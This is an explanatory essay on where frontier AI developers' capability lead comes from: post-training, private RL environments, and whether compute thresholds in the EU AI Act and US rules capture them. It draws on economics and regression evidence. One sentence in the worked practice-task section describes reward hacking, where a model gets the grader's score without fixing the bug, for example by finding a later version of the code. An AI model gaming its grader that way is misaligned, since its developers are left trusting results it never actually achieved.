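# Where the Advantage of Frontier AI Developers Comes From, and Whether Compute Rules Reach It

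## The argument and the background it needs

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments that want to regulate these models need a way to distinguish them from less capable ones. They have usually done this by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, known as training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the two best-known thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports to the government for models above 10²⁶.

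Some researchers and developers think such rules now measure the wrong thing. As a chain of premises, their argument runs:

1. Post-training, meaning all the training that follows a model's first long pass over text, now supplies much of what the best models can do.
2. Good post-training depends on practice environments, evaluations and data that the leading developers keep private.
3. Rivals who start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot match that private material.
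4. Compute rules count mainly the first pass, pretraining.
5. So regulators who rely on compute rules miss the part of training that decides which models lead.

Different sources support different steps of the argument. On compute, writers at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind argue in a joint post that developers now rely on several techniques that raise capability and that the rules often don't count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong. The steps about private material come largely from industry. Prime Intellect, a company that runs an open exchange for practice environments, warns that closed ones could entrench the big laboratories' lead. Its engineers concede in the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, on one of the company's own models, that open environments and evaluations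 still fall short of what frontier laboratories have in-house. Because Prime Intellect has an open alternative to promote, these two documents count as a single source with a stake in the claim.

The five premises can fail independently, so each is tested separately below. Post-training may matter less than premise 1 implies. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, open developers have advanced quickly over two years in reinforcement learning and inference but barely in model size, which suggests that size may be what they lack. Private material may also not stay private for long. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects the data for newer kinds of task to become more private, but says that fast followers, often in China, later buy the leaders' environments at a steep discount.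 That would make the private material a temporary advantage. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that pools many benchmarks. Premise 4 needs checking against the legal texts, because the AI Act's recitals mention fine-tuning and synthetic data alongside pretraining.

Premise 3 fits oddly into the argument because the evidence on it weakens one part and strengthens another. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters took a downloaded model to scores near the frontier with a final training run that cost under $450,000. If many companies can do the same, the leaders' private material protects them less than the argument requires. But the compute rules would then look worse, because a developer could produce a model that deserves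 scrutiny with only a tiny training run of its own. Whether a rule would cover that model depends on whether the law also counts the computation used to train the downloaded model.

### How a model is made

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks.

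Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good responses to prompts. The arithmetic is the same as before, and only the data differ. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task with no example response to copy, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a recent version of this sequence. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RL. It then trained a single model to imitate all the experts. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

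A developer can also start partway through the training process, using another developer's model. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already post-trained. The model a developer starts from is called its base model, so a base model may already include another developer's RL training.

The line between pretraining and post-training is not sharp. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list a further stage, midtraining, in which the model still predicts the next token but on a smaller, curated body of text. Midtraining is literally post-training because it follows pretraining, but it works the same way as pretraining. Developers also feed successful RL attempts back into midtraining as examples. Song and colleagues mix all the data sources in one continuous process, which gave higher accuracy on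 a reasoning task than separate stages did for the same total compute. Their test model had only 124 million parameters, far too small for any compute rule to cover. If large developers adopted the method, though, a regulator who counted only pretraining would have trouble determining where it ended.

### One practice task, step by step

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier laboratories, newer AI companies and startups that build RL environments, and describe the parts of a typical task. Suppose a program that counts the days between two dates gives the wrong answer in leap years.

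The model first receives a prompt that describes the bug and asks for a fix. It works in an environment that contains a copy of the program's code from when the bug was present, an operating system, and tools to read, edit and run the files. The model might then list the files, open the one that handles dates, run the program with the date 29 February, change two lines and run it again. The output of each action goes back to the model as text, and the model uses it to choose its next action.

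When the model stops, a grader scores its attempt. Here the grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour of the code. The attempt scores 1 if the leap-year tests, which failed before, now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise it scores 0. A badly designed grader trains the model to do the wrong thing. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which the model gets the score without solving the problem, for instance by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

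The last step changes the weights. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and because it picks its words partly at random the attempts differ. In group relative policy optimization, the method DeepSeek used, the training program compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the simplest form, attempt *i* gets the signal

signalᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score of the group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the program makes the successful sequences of actions more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, the average is 0 and every signal is 0. If all eight succeed, the average is 1 and every signal is again 0. In both cases the weights stay where they were and the developer has spent the computation for nothing.

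That is why the people who build these tasks care so much about their difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2 per cent success rate will usually succeed at least once in 64 attempts, since the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 per cent. One person also suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

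So a task is useful only to a model of a certain strength, and only for a while. For premise 2, this means that the owner of a private stock of tasks must keep replacing them as its models improve. It also weakens premise 3 somewhat, because tasks that the leaders have outgrown may be about the right difficulty for a follower's weaker model. This would fit Lambert's account of the second-hand trade.

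### Counting the computation

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Developers and regulators commonly estimate the total for a training run as

C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4N. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, with a P in place of the N, as an approximation for some large language models.

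The word "active" matters because many recent models send each token through only a part of their parameters. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, reports a model with 1 trillion parameters in all, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. That gives

C = 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 30 per cent of the European line. Anyone who put in the full trillion parameters by mistake would get 9.3 × 10²⁵ and place the same model far above it.

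The formula suits pretraining, where the model learns from existing text, but in RL the model must first generate the text it learns from. Song and colleagues count 2N operations to generate each token of an attempt and then the usual 6N to train on it, 8N altogether, so a regulator who applied the ordinary formula to those tokens would miss a quarter of the operations. The shortfall grows if the developer discards some attempts, because generating them takes 2N operations per token but their tokens are never counted in D. The formula also leaves out grading. Unit tests take little compute, but a language model that grades each attempt against a list of criteria has its own parameters and tokens, which N and D don't include. Even Song and colleagues' fuller sum omits unused attempts, evaluation and work lost to restarts.

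For a long time none of this made much difference. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1 per cent of pretraining compute and at most about 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended counting pretraining alone, partly because the rest was so small. Their other reasons were that the statistical laws linking compute to performance describe pretraining, and that the many companies that adapt finished models would otherwise have to recalculate the total for every version.

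Of the argument's reasons, the one now out of date is that post-training uses little compute. In its 2025 post, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Growth that fast cannot go on for long. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, and after that reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute. To reach that point, a developer with a model the size of Kimi K2 would have to generate and train on about 11.6 trillion tokens of attempts at problems, at 8N operations per token.

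The same post supports premise 1 by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the reasoning model o1 scored 77 per cent after extra training that probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. But the comparison relies on a guess that o1 was developed from GPT-4o. The reasoning model also uses far more computation on each answer, so the extra training alone cannot explain the full 29-point gain.

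A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law or policy places duties on a model or its developer. These duties range from notifying a regulator to testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, with decisions about safeguards left to better evidence. Ansari, who is much more critical of compute rules, still accepts thresholds in that role. This challenges premise 5, because a filter can ignore most of what makes a model capable and still pick out the right models, provided the companies with the best private tasks also do the largest training runs. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers thought it likely that frontier capabilities would keep appearing at the top of the spending range. But they worried that the computation regulators count might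 shrink as a share of what drives capability, until the filter began to pick out the wrong models.

### Two meanings of advantage

A developer's "advantage" can mean a capability lead, meaning that its models can do things rivals' models cannot yet do. It can also mean the developer's share of the profit from AI, as opposed to the shares that go to chip makers, cloud companies, suppliers of training tasks or customers.

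Technical leads and commercial success often occur together, but a developer can have one without the other. Lambert observed in April 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 had superb benchmark scores but very little presence in agents, the tools companies were then using to put AI to work. He also considered the reverse case, in which OpenAI and Anthropic might keep a good deal of their business revenue through customer relationships, inertia and better products even if coding ability stops improving much and open models catch up. A private stock of RL tasks could likewise give a developer a real technical lead while the firms that build the tasks take much of the money.

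The argument about compute rules needs only the capability lead. Lawmakers set thresholds because of what a model might do, and who keeps the profit hardly matters for that purpose. High revenue at a leading laboratory is therefore weak evidence for premises 1 to 3, since good salesmanship could also produce it. A commercially valuable lead can also be short. A four-month lead may be worth a great deal to a company selling subscriptions, but it gives a regulator worried about a dangerous ability only four months before that ability appears in a model anyone can download.

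## Economic theory: who profits from an innovation

A company can invent something valuable while other companies earn most of the money from it. Several recent papers on AI explain this using a framework that the economist David Teece published in 1986 and later revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. In this framework, who profits depends on what rivals can copy and what they can buy, so it is relevant to premises 2 and 3. However, it is a theory of profit, and the argument against compute rules depends on a lead in capability.

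### Copying, complementary assets and dominant designs

Appropriability is how well an innovator can stop others from copying an innovation. According to Teece, it depends on the nature of the technology and on how well the law protects it. A regime is tight when copying is hard, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. It is loose ("weak" in the 1986 article) when almost nothing prevents copying, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving optimisation problems.

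Patents rarely give an innovation strong protection from imitation. Rivals can often invent around them at modest cost, and patents do especially little to protect processes. Secrecy can protect a process, but only if the company can sell the product without revealing how it is made. Tacit knowledge, which people have never written down and teach mainly by demonstration, is also harder to copy than a written formula.

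An innovator usually needs other assets, such as factories, distributors or repair shops, to earn money from an innovation. Teece calls these complementary assets and sorts them by how they and the innovation depend on each other. Generic assets, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory, need no tailoring to the innovation. With specialised assets, only one depends on the other, while co-specialised assets and the innovation depend on each other. For example, Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed the engine. The dependence can also be unequal, as when container shipping relied on trucks more than trucking relied on containers, because a truck can switch to a flatbed at low cost.

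Who profits also depends on the stage of the industry. At first, companies compete with very different designs, volumes are low, and specialised equipment brings little benefit. Then one design becomes dominant, as the Model T did among cars and the DC-3 among airliners. Competition shifts to price, which gives an advantage to whoever owns the right factories and distribution channels. The innovator may lose at this point even if the industry adopts its basic idea, because an imitator's modified version can become the standard.

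The theory predicts that if copying is hard, the innovator will have time to build or buy the assets it lacks, or can license the invention if those assets are generic. If copying is easy and the necessary assets are specialised, imitators or the owners of those assets will probably take most of the profit.

Teece's main example is EMI, a British company that made records and electronics. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was much more sophisticated than ordinary hospital equipment, so hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not supply these and was slow to realise how much they mattered. Competitors could also take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare, two of these competitors, already had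 experienced sales and service staff for medical equipment. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

The EMI case isn't a clean test, because General Electric and Technicare improved on EMI's machine where they could, so EMI may have lost some of its technical lead as well as its profit. The US government also began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment in 1977, which shrank the market. The IBM PC is the opposite case. Its technology was ordinary, and it succeeded because of IBM's reputation, IBM's access to shops and the software that other companies wrote for it. Teece picked these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so they can't show how often it decides the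 outcome.

### Applying the framework to generative AI

*Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 working paper by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, examines whether a few companies will dominate the supply of AI models. It finds that patents offer little protection. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind current language models, in a freely available manuscript in 2017. Much AI research may also be too abstract to patent, and the field moves faster than patent offices.

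Secrecy and craft knowledge protect developers better. A company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights, training data and fine-tuning methods secret, which is Teece's condition for secrecy to work. Training also takes judgement that textbooks seldom teach, for example in choosing settings or designing reinforcement learning from human feedback. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with early genetic engineering, which spread slowly even though its science was public, because newcomers had to learn it alongside the pioneers.

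They then name six complementary assets that favour established companies:

- the chips, networks and software for training
- the capacity to run finished models for customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and metrics
- large amounts of non-public training data
- feedback from users, which can improve a model and so attract more users

Three of these loosely resemble the private material in premise 2. The benchmarks that Azoulay and colleagues discuss are mostly public ones, such as MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Sponsoring a public benchmark gives a company influence over how everyone measures progress, whereas a private evaluation gives the developer information that its rivals don't have. RL environments are not on the list and appear only in an example, Safety Gym, a collection of environments that OpenAI published. On user feedback, Azoulay and colleagues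 write that it is too early to say whether human feedback will give large companies a lasting edge.

The paper predicts a concentrated market in which newcomers mostly build applications on top of a few companies' models. The one exception it allows for is a "rogue" technology giant, perhaps Meta, that gives its models away for its own reasons. Several Chinese companies have since done this, which makes the prediction look weaker. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64 to 23 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, between January 2025 and July 2026. But switching between models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so the change there probably overstates the change in the whole market.

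### The dispute over how easily rivals can copy a model

Azoulay and colleagues are not quite consistent on appropriability. They say in their introduction that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep new companies out durably, but conclude in their detailed discussion that the pioneers enjoy a tight appropriability regime. Both claims can be true if the protection is real but temporary. Azoulay and colleagues do expect it to weaken as AI skills become less scarce and engineers change jobs. On that reading, premise 3 would be true at any given moment but not over a few years.

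Papers from 2026 often start from the opposite position. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that many AI-enabled capabilities face weak appropriability because general-purpose models can approximate them. But it is discussing frontier models that imitate specialised products for fields such as law and accounting. A frontier model's ability to copy a contract-review product is little evidence that anyone can copy the frontier model. *Going Headless?*, a companion article by Hydari and Muzaffar, lists things that make copying hard, including proprietary fine-tuning data and accumulated evaluation sets closely tied to the model. On that point it agrees with premise 2.

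*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also supports part of the argument. It says that pretraining data gives no advantage, since nearly everyone can collect the same public text, and that any data advantage comes from fine-tuning and operational data. But it says that companies accumulate such data through particular deployments. A law publisher or a hospital group could accumulate it as well as a frontier laboratory could. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) goes further and predicts that once models become interchangeable, the returns will go to whoever controls the co-specialised assets. Whether models will become interchangeable is the question in dispute.

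Taboga gives a reason to think that RL makes models harder to copy. A rival can collect a model's outputs and train on them, but it then learns only from situations that the original model got into. After a mistake of its own, the copy is in a situation it has no examples for. If the copy departs from the original's behaviour with probability ε at each step, independently, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

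1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If each step of a task independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent over 10 steps and 63 per cent over 100. A model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) has faced the consequences of its own errors in training and has had a chance to learn to recover from them.

The formula shows how departures accumulate, but not how many of them ruin the task. A follower can also copy first and then run its own RL, which would directly teach its model to recover from departures. The follower would need environments to do this, so private environments might matter most as a barrier to this step. Taboga leaves open how long the leaders' data advantage will last.

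Joshua Gans, an economist who replied to Azoulay and colleagues, agrees that companies will find it hard to keep others out of the market for models, but he disagrees about the complementary assets. In the 1990s, regulators and Gans himself expected the owners of the cables into people's homes to win the internet economy. Regulators worked to open up those networks, and by the time they had largely succeeded, nobody thought the telephone companies would win. The main winner was Google, which solved the problem of finding things in a large amount of information and did not exist when regulators began to worry. Gans expects the AI winner to be whichever company solves AI's biggest problem, and admits he has no idea what that problem is.

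This precedent exposes a weakness in the framework, which explains very well after the event which asset was decisive but is less useful for identifying it beforehand. A single precedent can't show that chips or data will stop mattering, but what happened to the cables could also happen to RL environments. The transformer may be a dominant design, as Azoulay and colleagues suggest, but post-training methods are still changing, so a large investment in tasks built for today's methods could lose its value.

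Share prices offer a rough test of the claim about complementary assets. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in two other Chinese companies that depend heavily on selling models fell within days, Zhipu AI by 35 per cent and MiniMax by 17 per cent. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but own cloud services or huge consumer products, lost about 1 per cent each. Taboga interprets this as a sign that complementary assets protected them, but warns that a war and a wider fall in chip shares make the price changes over those days harder to interpret. Another explanation is that AI models are a small part of what Alibaba and Tencent do, so their shares would have moved less in any case.

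### Five assets compared

Teece's questions apply to each asset that supposedly keeps the frontier developers ahead. The answers below assume that a rival already has a capable open-weight model to start from.

| Asset | How easily can a rival copy it? | Can a rival buy it? | What is it useless without? | What does the theory predict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | With great difficulty | Yes, or rent it, while supply lasts | Power, software and a model to train or run | Chip makers and owners of scarce capacity take a large share of the profit |
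| RL environments | Easily with the files, poorly from a model's outputs | Often, from specialist suppliers | Training compute and a model of suitable strength | A short lead for the owner, longer if it also has ample compute |
| Private evaluations | Hard while they stay secret | Partly; tests fitted to one developer's models are harder to buy | Models to test and staff who act on the results | Better decisions for the owner but little direct profit |
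| Usage data | Hard; outputs are visible but customers' corrections are not | Rarely, except by buying the company | Customers, serving capacity and permission to use the data | An edge for companies with many users, including some outside AI |
| Research staff | Slowly, because much of their knowledge is tacit | Yes, by hiring them | Compute for experiments | Staff take part of the profit as pay, and knowledge moves with them |

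Chips are the hardest to classify. Hydari and Muzaffar call compute generic because anyone can rent it. This is true for a small company that needs a few hundred chips for a week, but not at the scale of a frontier developer. Moonshot, for example, had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its capacity. Large blocks of compute are closer to what Teece calls a bottleneck, an asset in fixed supply that others need, than to a generic asset.

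Secrecy protects both environments and evaluations, because a customer who uses the finished model never sees the tasks it was trained on. If a rival obtains a copy of an environment, its owner can still train on it and loses only exclusivity. A leak can do more harm to an evaluation, which can lose all its value once its answers get into training data, because a high score may then reflect memorisation. Developers therefore have more reason to keep evaluations in-house than environments, which may be why the trade in environments is more visible.

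An AI developer can buy usage data, the record of customers' conversations and corrections, by acquiring a company that holds it. Taboga says that companies cannot buy this record and accumulate it only as they serve customers, but the same paper mentions that xAI obtained programmers' interaction data from the coding tool Cursor through an acquisition. A developer that has usage data may not be free to train on it. Hydari and Muzaffar note that the major developers' business terms exclude customers' data from training by default.

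Usage may also give a developer an advantage through what its customers learn, apart from any data it collects. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical company that builds a product on a developer's model and learns how to adapt it. That experience lowers the company's later costs with the same model but not with a competitor's, so it has a reason to stay. This protects the developer's revenue without making its model more capable. The paper also finds that the developer chooses to be least open when this effect is moderate, and more open when it is weak or very strong. If real companies behave this way, a developer's secrecy is poor evidence of how secure its position is.

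### Do environments and compute need each other?

The table treats the assets separately, but the argument about compute rules depends on how two of them, RL environments and compute, work together. An RL environment can improve a model only if the developer uses compute to generate attempts, grade them and update the weights. If compute also depends on environments for its value, the two are co-specialised, and private environments are not really an alternative to compute as the source of the leaders' advantage.

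The dependence in the first direction is certain, but it is weak at small scale. Suppose a follower buys 10,000 tasks and runs 64 attempts at each on a model with 32 billion active parameters, the size of Kimi K2. Suppose also that each attempt takes 50,000 tokens. At 8N operations per token, one pass through the whole collection takes

8 × (32 × 10⁹) × 50,000 × 64 × 10,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is less than 0.3 per cent of Kimi K2's pretraining compute. Ten passes would take under 3 per cent. Longer attempts or elaborate grading would raise the figure, but a company could rent this much. Thomson Reuters' inexpensive final training run fits the same pattern.

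Chips, like the trucks in the container example, have other uses. If a developer runs out of good tasks, it can use the same chips for pretraining or to serve customers. Chips themselves are therefore not co-specialised with any collection of tasks, and in Teece's terms the dependence is mostly one-way.

That changes when a developer wants to do RL on a very large scale. For a model like Kimi K2, matching pretraining compute with RL takes about 11.6 trillion tokens of attempts. At 64 attempts per task and 50,000 tokens per attempt, each task uses 3.2 million tokens, so a single pass would require about 3.6 million tasks. Ten passes would reduce that to 360,000, but by then the model would solve many of the tasks every time and learn nothing more from them. A developer with this much compute and only a few thousand tasks could not use the compute well for RL. At this scale, compute and tasks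 each limit how much the other is worth.

A collection of environments also depends more on a particular generation of models than on any particular chips, because a model learns only from tasks of about the right difficulty for it.

For premise 5, this means the developers with the largest RL programmes should stand out in any count of compute that includes RL, because those programmes need a vast amount of it as well as private tasks. A count of each company's own training compute would still miss followers that further train an open-weight model on a few thousand tasks.

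### From profit to regulation

An economic model of distillation shows how far profit and capability can come apart. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, assume that a competitor trains on the outputs of an established developer's model and that the copy always stays below the original in quality. A user who values quality at s gets a benefit of

sq − p

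from a model of quality q and price p, and picks whichever model gives more, or none if both give less than zero.

Suppose an original of quality 1 sells at a price of 0.5, and users' values of s are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With no competitor, everyone with s above 0.5 buys it, which is half the market. If a copy of quality 0.7 then appears at a price of 0.3, users prefer the original only if s − 0.5 is greater than 0.7s − 0.3, which means s must be above two-thirds. The original's share falls from half the market to a third, so its revenue from these users falls by a third. If the copy costs 0.2 instead, the original loses practically all of them, even though its lead in quality is still 0.3.

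The example holds the original's price fixed and leaves out what the competitor pays for the outputs it trains on. It also assumes that the copy stays worse, so it can't show whether distillation could close a capability gap. It does show that a developer can keep its whole technical lead and still lose most of its customers.

A model can also lose its commercial advantage over time without losing any of its capabilities. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the median frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. For a regulator worried about misuse, the model is still as dangerous as it was at release, and perhaps more so if people have since found better ways to use it.

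Several writers doubt that models will bring much lasting profit. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes developers as squeezed between powerful suppliers and customers who can switch instantly. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* predicts that developers will respond by building products that are hard to leave. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, adds that customers may develop the critical part themselves, as the robot maker Figure did when it judged that OpenAI's broad aims did not match its need for robot-specific models. If these writers are right, frontier developers could earn disappointing returns while remaining well ahead in capability, and premises 1 to 3 would be unaffected.

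Some complementary assets, such as training compute, non-public data and good evaluations, can make a model more capable. Others, such as brand, contracts and switching costs, help a company sell a model without making it any better. Serving capacity does some of both, since a developer can use the same chips to answer customers and to generate attempts in RL. Evidence that incumbents have strong complementary assets therefore supports the argument about compute rules only when those assets can improve models.

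The framework's users also had purposes other than choosing a regulatory trigger. Teece advises countries on how to keep the profits from their inventions, mainly by maintaining their manufacturing. Azoulay and colleagues want governments to preserve competition, for instance by sharing computing infrastructure with smaller companies and academics. They also point out that safety rules requiring expensive testing and governance can give an advantage to companies that already have safety teams, much as the European Union's privacy rules seem to have increased concentration among web service providers. A badly placed threshold could therefore give the largest developers a further commercial advantage while missing some of the models it was meant to cover.

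## Statistical studies: how much compute explains

If private tasks and data decide which models lead, the leading developers should get unusually high scores for the compute they use. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for this effect in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It finds that some companies have their own efficiency advantage, but that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. This is the most direct statistical evidence against premises 1 to 3, though its strength depends on how the paper measures compute and which test it uses.

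### The regression and a worked example

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with a correction for guessing. Because no score can exceed 100 per cent, Mertens and colleagues convert each one to log-odds. A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 73 per cent has 1 and 88 per cent has 2. They then estimate

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

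where yᵢ is the score of model *i* and the terms on the right are:

- β₀, a constant
- β log₁₀(cᵢ), the effect of training compute cᵢ, which they calculate as 6ND, so that β is the gain from ten times as much compute
- δₜ, shared progress, which is the same for every model from one of three release periods
- νⱼ, the developer's own technique or "secret sauce", which is the same for every model from developer *j* and is measured against a group of small developers
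- εᵢ, whatever is left over for the individual model

The estimate of β is 0.79. Dividing any other term by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. For example, shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Suppose a model scores 50 per cent. A 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is 0.875 of a tenfold step, so it adds 0.875 × 0.79 = 0.69 to the log-odds and raises the score to about 67 per cent. The largest developer advantage in the study, about 61-fold, adds 1.41 and raises the score from 50 to about 80 per cent. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, which adds 2.92 and raises the score from 50 to about 95 per cent. Compute has the largest effect in this calculation because it grew so much; a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the score exactly as much as a tenfold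 increase in compute.

Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to divide up the variation in scores. They add compute, period and developer to the regression in every possible order and average how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation, developers about 18 per cent and shared progress about 3 per cent, leaving 47 per cent unexplained. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45 per cent, developers 14 per cent and shared progress about 5 per cent, leaving 36 per cent unexplained. When they split those 122 models at the median of training compute, the developer share rises to as much as 34 per cent. The unexplained share is 39 per cent among the larger models and 32 per cent among the smaller ones.

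These shares depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th, so compute could explain a lot of the differences between models. If three leading companies all trained with the same compute, it would explain none of the differences between them, even if it was essential to all three. A regulator who wants to separate frontier models from the rest needs the wide comparison, and the study supports using compute as a filter for that purpose. Premise 3 is about rivals who may have similar amounts of compute, and the study is much less informative about them.

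### How firm is the frontier result?

Mertens and colleagues calculate the 80 to 90 per cent figure separately from the Shapley shares. They take the best model in a period, add up its terms in the regression and calculate what fraction of the total is compute. The fraction was 77 per cent for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last.

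A fraction like this depends on the amount of compute at which counting starts. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if counting starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly a million times less than Llama 2 70B used. If it starts at 10²², the percentages become 52 and 81. Neither starting point is the correct one, so the change between two models is more informative than the share within one.

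GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 per cent and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 per cent, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 of this difference to compute, 0.7 to shared progress, 0.3 to the developer and the remaining −1.3 to the individual models. On these estimates, compute alone would explain more than the whole difference, and GPT-4.5 would be a rather inefficient model.

That conclusion relies on GPT-4.5 having used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI has not published the figure. The study takes its estimates for 16 models, most of them closed, from one website, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, so 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would give only 1.4 × 10²⁷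 FLOP. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, Epoch AI's ranges give about 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶. An Epoch AI researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. Epoch AI has also published a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵, though with low confidence.

Mertens and colleagues anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. The best model in the last period was then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2 per cent, and they report that scaling still dominates. But they put its compute at about 6 × 10²⁵, which is the result of applying the formula to all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only 37 billion parameters are active, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same mistake would put Kimi K2 above the European threshold.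 The components in the repeated analysis also add up to 1.2, although the two scores differ by 1.8, so at least one published number is wrong.

The table keeps the study's value of β and changes only the compute.

| Best model of the last period | Compute in FLOP | Increase over Llama 2 70B | Gain from compute, in log-odds | Gain to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as in the study | 4 × 10²⁷ | About 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 2.5 |
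| GPT-4.5, from hardware at 40 per cent of full speed | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | About 150- to 700-fold | 1.7 to 2.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5, lower published estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | About 75-fold | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3, all parameters | 6 × 10²⁵ | About 70-fold | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Compute remains the largest contributor to GPT-4.5's gain on every estimate, at 60 per cent or more, but it explains only about a quarter of DeepSeek V3's. These figures are rough, because correcting the whole dataset would change β too. Random errors in compute tend to make β too small, which would understate the role of compute. But the study's own estimate of β for the larger models from major developers is only 0.47. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute raises a score from 50 to about 85 per cent, not 95.

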